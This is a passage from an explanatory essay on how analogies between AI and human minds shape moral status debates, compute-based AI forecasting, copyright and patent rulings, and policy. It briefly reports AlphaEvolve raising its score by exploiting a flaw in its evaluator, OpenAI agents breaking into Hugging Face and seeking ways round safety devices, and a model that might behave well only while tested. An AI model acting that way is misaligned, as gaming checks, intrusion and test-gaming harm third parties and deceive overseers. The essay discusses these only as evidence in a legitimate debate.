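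Finally, even if models don't think as we do, they don't necessarily lack moral status. Some people infer that they do, but this assumes that only beings who think like people matter morally, and animals are a strong counterexample. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, but most people would think it wrong to torture one. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that an animal matters morally if it can suffer, not if it can reason. Someone who agrees with Seth can still deny that today's models have moral status, but on the grounds that they aren't alive and so probably can't suffer.

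| Inference | Missing premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models have some human skills, so they have general ability | Skills go together in models as they do in people | Weak; test each ability |
| Models think like us, so they have our limits and pace | Our limits come from how we think | Fails for sleep and copying; holds for limits set by the task |
| Models reason like us, so they have our motives | Reasoning produces those motives | Fails, though training text may lead models to imitate them |
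| Models reason, so they are conscious and have moral status | What links reasoning to experience in people is present in models, and experience gives moral status | Unsettled |
| Models work differently, so their ability has a ceiling | Only the human way can produce the ability | Fails for proving theorems; open for some other abilities |
| Models don't think or want as we do, so they are harmless | Harm requires human-like thoughts or wishes | Fails |
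| Models don't think like us, so they have no moral status | Only beings that think like us matter morally | Fails as it stands; a lack of any capacity to suffer would be a better reason |

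## Brains, evolution and human learning as guides to forecasting AI

People also use comparisons with the brain to predict when machines will match human abilities. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated, partly from what the retina does, that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach this speed and machines would be as intelligent as people. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but no machine was as intelligent as people by 2010.

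Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to run a mind once the software existed. Machine learning produces that software through training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. Later forecasters therefore tried to estimate the computing needed for training too.

### One brain for one lifetime

In 2020 two researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, wrote reports on this question. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP a computer must perform each second to do tasks as well as a brain. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

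A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries roughly 0.1 to 2 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith compared this range with other estimates, including one based on the most computing the brain's energy supply could physically support. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

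He also warned that the right software might be very hard to create. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could already perform 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. So if he was right, engineers had fast enough hardware and still couldn't build a machine as capable as a person.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, drew on Carlsmith's work to estimate the cost of training "transformative AI", which she expected to raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. She started from several quantities in biology, which she called anchors. One is the computing that a person's brain does as she grows up. It takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to get from birth to peak productivity, so the total is

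10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI companies have since passed that mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the mark. It puts xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the mark, but cautions that this figure relies largely on vague public statements by xAI.

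So a lifetime's worth of computing isn't enough by itself to produce a person's abilities. GPT-4's training used far more than that, and it still did worse than young children at choosing a substitute for a missing tool. But Cotra never claimed it would be enough. She set her median for the lifetime anchor 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because models learn from much more data than people do, and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also gave the anchor only about a 5% chance of being the right guide, arguing that if so little computing were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

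Grok 4's training used only half as many raw FLOP as her median estimate. But her estimates assumed the methods of 2020, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, says that training has since become about three times as efficient every year. Over five years that is a factor of 3⁵ = 243, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, more than 100 times her median. No model has yet had the economic effect she described, so the true requirement is probably higher than her median. This doesn't rule out the lifetime anchor, because she allowed for a long tail of higher values.

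The estimate of a human lifetime's computation is also very uncertain. Carlsmith's range puts it anywhere from 10²² FLOP, which GPT-3 had passed by 2020, to 10²⁶ FLOP, which GPT-4 never reached. We can't tell from any of these totals whether a model learns by a procedure like ours.

### From worms to 2052

Cotra's most expensive anchor is evolution. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. The first neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago, so evolution used

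10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She thought it about 90% likely that this much computing, or less, would be enough.

She put more weight on estimates for a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain. The cost of training one is

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

How many seconds a training example takes depends on how long the model has to act before its performance can be scored. A model that predicts the next word can be scored immediately, whereas one that runs a company might have to act for a year first. Going from one second to one year multiplies the compute needed by about 30 million, which is the main reason Cotra's median estimates for such a network ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

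She then combined the anchors, giving more weight to the ones she found plausible, and estimated when a developer could afford that much computing. Epoch AI explains that this method treats computing as a key bottleneck for AI progress. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier blog post about her report, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

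The middle date now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and Cotra had moved hers to 2040 by 2022. She came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was closer to 200%. With all three combined, she expected the effective amount of computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to factors of about 2,200 and 1.5 million.

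Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a paper that measured how much less computing newer image-recognition systems needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while researchers working on the best language models still had many. She had acknowledged spending less time on this rate than on any other part of the forecast. When John Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

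So the known error was in a trend, not in the biology. The anchors could still be wrong, because nobody will know how much computing transformative AI needs until someone builds it. According to the post, the forecast would barely change if every anchor were dropped except a brain-sized network that learns from tasks of hours to days, which could be due to good design or luck.

### Whether the brain is a useful anchor

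Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they also use computation too differently, so the comparison would fail Bartha's requirement that no known difference breaks the connection. He adds that the amount of computing required falls as engineers learn more about how to design a mind.

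The comparison with energy is a little unfair. Developers have found that models improve fairly predictably when trained with more computing, and nothing similar is true of wasting more electricity. But his other point is a good one, and the error in Cotra's forecast supports it. She misjudged how fast people would learn to do more with the same computing.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a more modest use of the method. If you know you can walk to a town in ten hours, then ten hours is the most the trip should take, even though you might find a bus. Similarly, if developers could build transformative AI by training an enormous network, they should have it by the time they can afford that network, either by this route or by a cheaper one.

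This reply works only if scaling up existing methods would eventually produce transformative AI. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would level off not far above GPT-3. Models have since gone well beyond that, which counts against his view, but developers have also added reinforcement learning on checked answers, so nobody has tested exactly the case he described. Also, someone who knows only an upper limit on the date, such as that transformative AI will probably come by 2052, still doesn't know whether to prepare for it in 2030. Cotra read her own result as a rough central estimate, not just as a limit.

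### Evolution as a model of training

Evolution is also a popular analogy for the abilities and goals that training produces. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that AI development might take a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities would quickly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not. His main example is humans. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and the intelligence that helped them hunt and make tools was also enough to put people on the Moon. But people didn't end up wanting as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

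One reason to expect this difference is that failed rockets tend to correct an engineer's false beliefs about rockets, but nothing comparable corrects her wish to have only one child.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. A person's genes don't record what she learns during her life, so most of it used to die with her. Once people passed on more of what they knew through language and culture, knowledge built up over generations, and human abilities rose quickly with little genetic change. Training a model has no such bottleneck, because the weights keep what the model has learned and the training text already contains much of that accumulated knowledge.

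This is a strong reply to the claim that models will jump because people did. It doesn't rule out a jump from another cause, such as AI systems taking over the research that improves them. Developers can watch a model in a new situation and correct it, whereas natural selection couldn't correct our ancestors' response to contraceptives before contraceptives existed. But developers can correct only the behaviour they notice. AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator. This is better evidence for Soares's worry about goals than anything in human prehistory, because it comes from an AI system.

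Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 against most of the analogies in debates about AI risk, partly because people use them selectively. One could just as well compare AI systems to golden retrievers, which people have bred to be friendly. Breeders choose dogs by how they behave, which is closer to how developers train a model than natural selection is. But people have also bred dogs to fight. We can't predict how a particular model will turn out from either dog breeding or human evolution, because that depends on what its training rewards and how the model learns to get the reward, both of which researchers can study directly.

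### Predicting what people will discover

Some of Deutsch's followers think forecasts of AI are impossible in principle, for a reason that goes back to Karl Popper. If we could predict the content of a future discovery, we would already know it, so it wouldn't be a future discovery. Popper concluded that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, or how history will go where it depends on that growth.

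One of these followers has used the argument against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass people within a few years. The follower says Kokotajlo and his colleagues can't extrapolate to ideas that nobody has had yet. A reader objected that some people, known as superforecasters, have an unusually good record of predicting events. Another reader answered that no superforecaster has ever predicted the content of a new scientific discovery.

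Both readers can be right, because we can predict a rate of progress without predicting what anyone will discover. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Moravec was right that supercomputers would be fast enough by 2010, and if anything too cautious, though he couldn't have designed the chips they used. He extrapolated from a long record of engineers finding improvements.

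He was wrong about intelligent machines because there was no record of how much intelligence a given amount of computing would produce. The rate of progress is easiest to predict when progress comes from many small steps that resemble earlier ones. If AGI depends on a single missing idea, as Deutsch thinks, graphs of past progress can't be used to predict when somebody will have it. So Popper's argument counts against *AI 2027* only with the added premise that today's methods lack something essential. People who disagree about *AI 2027* mostly disagree about that premise, which Popper's argument does not establish.

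The argument also makes it harder to be confident that nothing dramatic will happen. If nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can be sure that the missing idea won't turn up next year. The critic of *AI 2027* still predicts that AI systems will automate narrow tasks without causing long-term unemployment. That prediction also depends on future discoveries.

### What would prove LeCun wrong

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that people learn how the physical world works mostly by watching it and acting in it, and that text is a poor substitute.

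LeCun is talking about the whole range of human intelligence, so a language model can't refute him just by proving a theorem, however hard. It would also have to do the things he thinks text can't teach. For example, developers could connect a model to a robot in a kitchen it had never seen. If it learned to cook and clean up there with about as much practice as a teenager needs, and did as well at other unfamiliar physical tasks, it would be hard to maintain that language models can't match human intelligence.

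Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model. Current ones also take in images, and developers train them by trial and reward, so LeCun could say after a success that these additions were responsible. One fair rule would be to count any system that still learns mainly by predicting tokens. "Path" is also ambiguous, because a language model might discover the design for a different kind of system that then reached human-level intelligence. LeCun would have been right that the final system wasn't a language model, but anyone who expected slow progress because of his claim would have been badly misled.

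### Trends in what models can do

Forecasters can avoid comparisons with brains and evolution by measuring what models do and extending the trend. METR, for example, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then finds the task length, in human time, at which a model fails half the time. The human times are used only to measure how hard the tasks are, so nobody has to assume that the model does them the way people do.

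In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In May 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than that.

The length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The choice between these rates matters a lot. A working month is about 167 hours, and

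log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4,

so models need about 3.4 more doublings to get from 16 hours to a month. That would take ten months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, compared with about 126 for GPT-4 in an earlier edition of the index. The index can capture progress that a count of FLOP would miss. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 did better on most tests. But nobody knows what score would show that a system can do everything a person can. A single score can also hide differences between skills. Astra has the highest score of any model in mathematics, at 170, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

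Experts who have seen these trends still disagree by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

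Much of this spread comes from different definitions of AGI. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Metaculus uses a list of tests. Even on Metaculus, a stricter definition moves the date by four years. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

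### From tests to research

Many people follow these trends because they want to know when AI systems will be able to do AI research, which might speed up everything else. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a guess by the AI Futures team, the group behind *AI 2027*, that this will require systems that can handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months. It adds that the corresponding figure on METR's chart might be quite different.

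Research could well be different, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and a researcher often has neither. She has to decide what to work on, notice when a surprising result is really a mistake, and give up on an idea that isn't working. If a person can complete a month-long programming job without help, we have some reason to think she could learn to do these things as well. To expect the same of a model, we have to assume that long, well-defined tasks and open-ended research go together in models as they do in people, so the forecast again relies on analogy for research, where it matters most.

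The little direct evidence we have suggests that AI agents can be capable engineers without being equally good researchers. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished AI papers, but they didn't satisfy the researchers who wrote them. Better models may close this gap.

It would be better to look for trends in research itself than in test scores. *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, but this measures how much they use the agents, not how much they discover with them. A survey of mathematics preprints comes closer to measuring discovery. In August 2026, 25% of them acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may not always disclose their use of AI, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. But if that 6% keeps rising,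 and similar figures rise in subjects where checking is slow, forecasters won't need to guess from test scores whether models can do research.

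## The comparison with human learning in law and policy

Someone who has read a book can draw on it for the rest of her life without paying the author again. The dispute over whether a company may train a model on the same book is therefore partly about whether training is like reading. In American law, copying a protected work without permission is usually illegal unless it is "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on its market. Two judges of the same federal court applied these factors to language models two days apart in June 2025, and they disagreed about the comparison with human learning.

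### Schoolchildren and competing books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a claim by three authors against Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned millions of others, and trained the models behind Claude on selections from both.

The authors themselves argued that using their books to train a model was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to refuse. Alsup replied that authors have never had this power over people: "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts." A reader may have to pay for her copy, but he said that charging her each time she remembered it or drew on it in her own writing would be unthinkable. The authors also feared an explosion of competing works, and Alsup said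 they could make the same complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well".

The judge in the case against Anthropic ruled that the training was fair use but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, so no appeals court has reviewed his comparison with human learning.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison with human learning in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. He called it an "inapt analogy" because teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He doubted that AI-written books would affect Agatha Christie's sales much, but thought they might keep the next Agatha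 Christie from getting noticed. He called this harm market dilution and expected it to decide many future cases against AI companies.

Meta still won, because the authors who sued had barely mentioned market dilution. They offered no evidence about whether Llama could write books that competed with theirs, or how many sales such books would take from them.

Chhabria also considered the comparison when deciding whether Meta's use was "transformative", meaning roughly that it served a new purpose, which makes a use more likely to be fair. Some law professors argued that it was not, because a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's use had the same purpose as the book. Chhabria answered that a model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words billions of times, which is not how anyone reads. This difference helped Meta, although Meta had told the US Copyright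 Office that training was "similar to human learning", as a reason for allowing it.

If both sides can use the similarity between human and AI learning to support their case, it probably isn't what matters. Copyright exists mainly to preserve people's incentive to create, and for that purpose it makes little difference how a competitor learned to write. A woman who learned exactly as other children do but could finish a million novels a day would threaten other novelists' incomes as much as any model would. Almost nobody would be threatened by a model that wrote one book a year, even if it learned in a way completely unlike a person's.

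Alsup has a better argument that doesn't depend on the comparison to schoolchildren. Copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. If a writing school produced thousands of good novelists, established novelists would lose sales but have no legal claim. Chhabria replies that Meta did copy the books, and that its product writes better because of the expression in them.

On his view, a judge should compare the market with what it would be if companies had trained their models without copyrighted books, not with a world that has no models. Suppose models trained only on out-of-copyright books would take 100,000 sales a year from romance novelists, and models trained on protected books as well would take 150,000. Only 50,000 of those lost sales would come from the copying. This rule depends entirely on effects on the market, so no one has to decide whether models learn as people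 do. But the difference would be very hard to measure, since companies rarely train otherwise identical models with and without protected books.

The U.S. Copyright Office had rejected the comparison a month earlier in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It pointed out that learning doesn't excuse every kind of copying, even when the learner is a person. A student, for example, can't copy all the books in a library for her own education. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library in much the same way, so this part of the Office's argument is compatible with his ruling.

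The Office also argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training uses perfect copies and produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale. The contrast between impressions and copies is uneven, because a student also reads from a perfect copy and what a model retains of a book is usually imperfect too. Speed and scale are better reasons for treating models differently, because they affect the market.

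Elsewhere the Office relies on a model's purpose. It thinks training a general model on varied material will often be transformative, but less so if the model serves the same audience as the works it learned from. For example, a company might train a model on songs to remove distortion from recordings or to generate new songs for the same listeners. The Office considers the first use more transformative, although both models could learn from the songs in the same way. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025) notes that the Office's report was a "pre-publication" version and that it was unclear how much of it would become the Office's policy.

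### What stays in the model

Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on what a model contains after training. Both cases depended on questions of copying and storage, so neither court had to decide whether training is like human learning.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The main remaining copyright question was whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided that it wasn't, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her as saying that the model's weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features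 which they have learnt".

A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o did contain copies. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records that GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, with web search turned off. The chatbot gave slightly altered versions of the lyrics. The court compared these with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics.

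According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect statistical patterns. The court thought it was enough that the song lyrics were physically fixed somewhere in the parameters and that people could retrieve them, even though nobody could point to a separate file for each song. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them, unless the owner objects. The court held that this exception covers preparing the training data but not memorising songs in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics the chatbot produced, because users had asked only simple questions and had not provoked the copying.

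The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that both sides in London agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights don't store the pictures, whereas in Munich GEMA had shown that the model could output the lyrics. The London case might have been closer with different evidence. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, mostly ones that appeared many times in its training data. So a model can learn general patterns from most works and memorise a few.

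A fan who knows "Atemlos" by heart also stores the lyrics in a network of connections and can produce them on request, but nobody considers her brain an illegal copy. If the law treated a model's memory like hers, OpenAI would have won on this point. The similarity in storage is irrelevant to protecting songwriters, because OpenAI can duplicate its model and offer it to millions of people, which nobody can do with the fan's brain.

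A court could also protect songwriters by forbidding a company to offer the public a system that supplies their lyrics on request. The Munich court did this, but its ruling on storage goes further, because it would apply even if a filter blocked every lyric. Alsup, by contrast, assumed that the models behind Claude had memorised many books almost word for word but still found the training fair, partly because the authors didn't claim that any infringing text had reached users. His approach fits the purpose of the law as long as the filters work. A rule about storage makes more sense for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the filter.

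Neither European ruling is final. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal in the Getty case, and Förster (2026), a German law professor, wrote in April that the Munich case was still under appeal. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, also mentions a case in which a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction. The answer could bind courts across the EU.

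### Inventions that nobody conceived

A patent application must name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor in applications for a food container and a flashing light. A US appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022 because the Patent Act says that an inventor is an "individual", which normally means a human being. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2023. It added that a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf, but that owning a machine did not entitle Thaler to claim the inventions.

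Neither court had to decide whether DABUS reasons as people do. Thaler would have lost even if it did, because DABUS is not a human being.

American law also requires conception, meaning that the inventor forms in her mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. This requirement, which is much older than AI, separates the person who had the idea from assistants who only built or tested it, which helps settle who owns the patent. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance that applies the same test when people use AI. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database. A person who uses an AI system's output can still be the inventor, but only if she conceived the invention herself.

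Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that will block a certain protein, and the model gives her one that works. She had the goal, but American courts have long distinguished having a goal from conceiving the way to reach it. If the model was the first to specify the molecule, perhaps nobody conceived it. The chemist might argue that she conceived it when she read the output and saw that it would work. Under the Patent Office's 2024 guidance, recognising the value of an AI system's output wasn't necessarily enough, but the office withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the answer now depends on case law that judges developed for human inventors.

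If no person counts as the inventor, the company can't get a valid patent. It can publish the molecule, which lets anyone use it, or keep it secret. It might also name the chemist as the inventor and play down what the model did. The Patent Office normally accepts the names on an application, although a competitor can later challenge them in court. So the rule gives companies a reason to hide their use of AI, which makes it harder to find out what AI systems contribute to science.

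In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that an inventor must be human, but let Stephen Thaler name himself as the person who had prompted his AI system, DABUS, to produce the invention. The same invention might therefore have a valid inventor in Germany and none in the United States.

Patents exist to encourage people to develop inventions and disclose how they work. A model doesn't need this encouragement, but a company testing a molecule it proposes does, because clinical trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars whoever had the idea. Requiring human conception therefore serves this purpose poorly. Under American law, the way an invention was made can't count against its patentability. Congress added this rule in 1952 so that patient experiment would count as much as a flash of genius.

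A rule about effects could depend on whether the invention is new, whether the applicant has explained it fully, and whether anyone would develop it without a patent. The risk is that a company with enough computers could patent hundreds of molecules at once, much as OpenAI released its October manuscripts, and leave its competitors little to work on in a whole field. Patent examiners could limit this by asking, under the existing test of obviousness, whether a molecule would be obvious to a chemist who has a good model. The company has done little to deserve 20 years of exclusive rights if that chemist could find the molecule in an afternoon.

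None of this affects most of the mathematical results AI systems have produced. Nobody can patent a theorem, and copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the ideas in it, so anyone may use the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, no matter who is named as the paper's author.

### Works without an author

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing another of his AI systems as the author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court noted that the Copyright Act assumes authors can own property and sign documents, and that they have a lifespan, since protection usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

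The court didn't say that a picture made with AI can never have an author. Thaler had listed the machine as the only author, and the court didn't consider his argument that he was the author himself because he raised it too late. The harder cases involve people who do a lot of work with an image generator. Jason Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up his claim to the parts the machine had generated, and he sued. The Office says prompts alone usually don't give a person enough control over the picture's appearance to count as its author.

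Photographers don't control every leaf in a landscape either, but they have been able to own the copyright in their photographs since the nineteenth century. The relevant comparison is between Allen and a photographer, not between the image generator and a painter. If the purpose of copyright is to encourage people to make worthwhile pictures, a court could ask whether anyone would have made this one without protection. But that would be difficult to answer for each picture, and an image generator can make thousands in a day. It is easier to judge how much a person contributed, so a rule about authorship may work better in practice than asking whether protection led to the picture.

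In 1988 the UK adopted a rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and protects the work for 50 years. This gives the work an owner without requiring anyone to claim that the computer has a mind or that the person created the work themselves.

### Minds, libraries and electricity

Comparisons also influence policy before a case reaches a court. *AI is Like…* (2023), a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies that people have used for AI, including a brain, a tool, an alien and a weapon. Maas describes how metaphors affect what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems governments notice and how they debate them, and what legislators and judges decide. He is concerned that people adopt a metaphor without noticing the assumptions that come with it, and he doesn't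 try to pick a single correct one.

The early internet shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. In 1991 a New York judge compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop, which isn't responsible for every statement in the books it sells. In 1995 another New York judge treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher because it removed offensive messages, and held it responsible for messages it had left up. Together the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress wanted them to moderate, so in 1996 it passed a law that directly barred treating them as the publisher of what their users wrote.

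Three of the broadest comparisons for AI lead to quite different policies. Someone who thinks of an advanced model as a mind will want to know what it is trying to do, whether it would deceive its testers, and perhaps whether people could harm it. The policies that follow include tests for hidden goals, limits on what a system can reach, and possibly legal rights. The comparison can also help companies escape blame by letting them say the model did it. Legal personhood doesn't follow from having a mind, though. Companies are legal persons because this makes it easier to trade with them and sue them, not because anyone thinks they can feel pain.

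If large models are cultural technologies like print, as Farrell and colleagues argue, policymakers will ask who supplied the knowledge, who profits from it and how it changes on the way to the reader. Those questions lead to payments for writers, rules about showing sources, and support for the editors, teachers and researchers who judge whether a claim is true. This is a natural way to think about the copyright cases, but it helps less with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because print and library catalogues do not act on their own.

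Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defend a third comparison in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. A new method may spread slowly even after engineers have made it work, because companies have to find uses for it, reorganise around it and satisfy regulators. For example, factories took about 40 years to rearrange their buildings to suit electric motors, and gained little from the motors until they did.

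Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to prepare for a range of problems by improving defences, monitoring how people use AI and requiring reports of accidents. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting advanced models to a few trusted companies, which could concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find flaws. They also doubt that developers can ensure safety through the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from a scam, so they think many defences belong elsewhere, such as in email filters.

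This is good advice for risks that depend on how widely people use a technology. But an AI system may be dangerous before it spreads through the economy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so slow adoption by other companies would not have prevented the damage. Unlike electricity, an AI agent can also search for a way round a safety device. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that such attacks happen and still recommend better defences, but we can't infer from the comparison with earlier technologies how fast those defences must improve.

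Legislators could deal with much of this without deciding whether AI agents are more like minds, catalogues or ordinary software. They could require any company that runs agents with internet access to record what the agents do, to be able to stop them quickly, and to pay for the damage they cause. The requirement to pay resembles the old rule that the owner of a dangerous animal must pay if it hurts someone, regardless of what the animal was thinking.

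A rule that applies only after damage occurs comes too late if the damage is very large, so regulators also need to predict what a system will do. To do that they may have to look inside it, because a model that behaves well only while people are testing it would pass any test of its behaviour. How a model works is then useful evidence about its likely effects, even though regulators aren't concerned with whether it resembles a person. Rules to protect AI systems themselves, however, can't be stated only in terms of effects on people. Legislators would have to decide whether a system can be harmed, which depends on what kind of thing it is.
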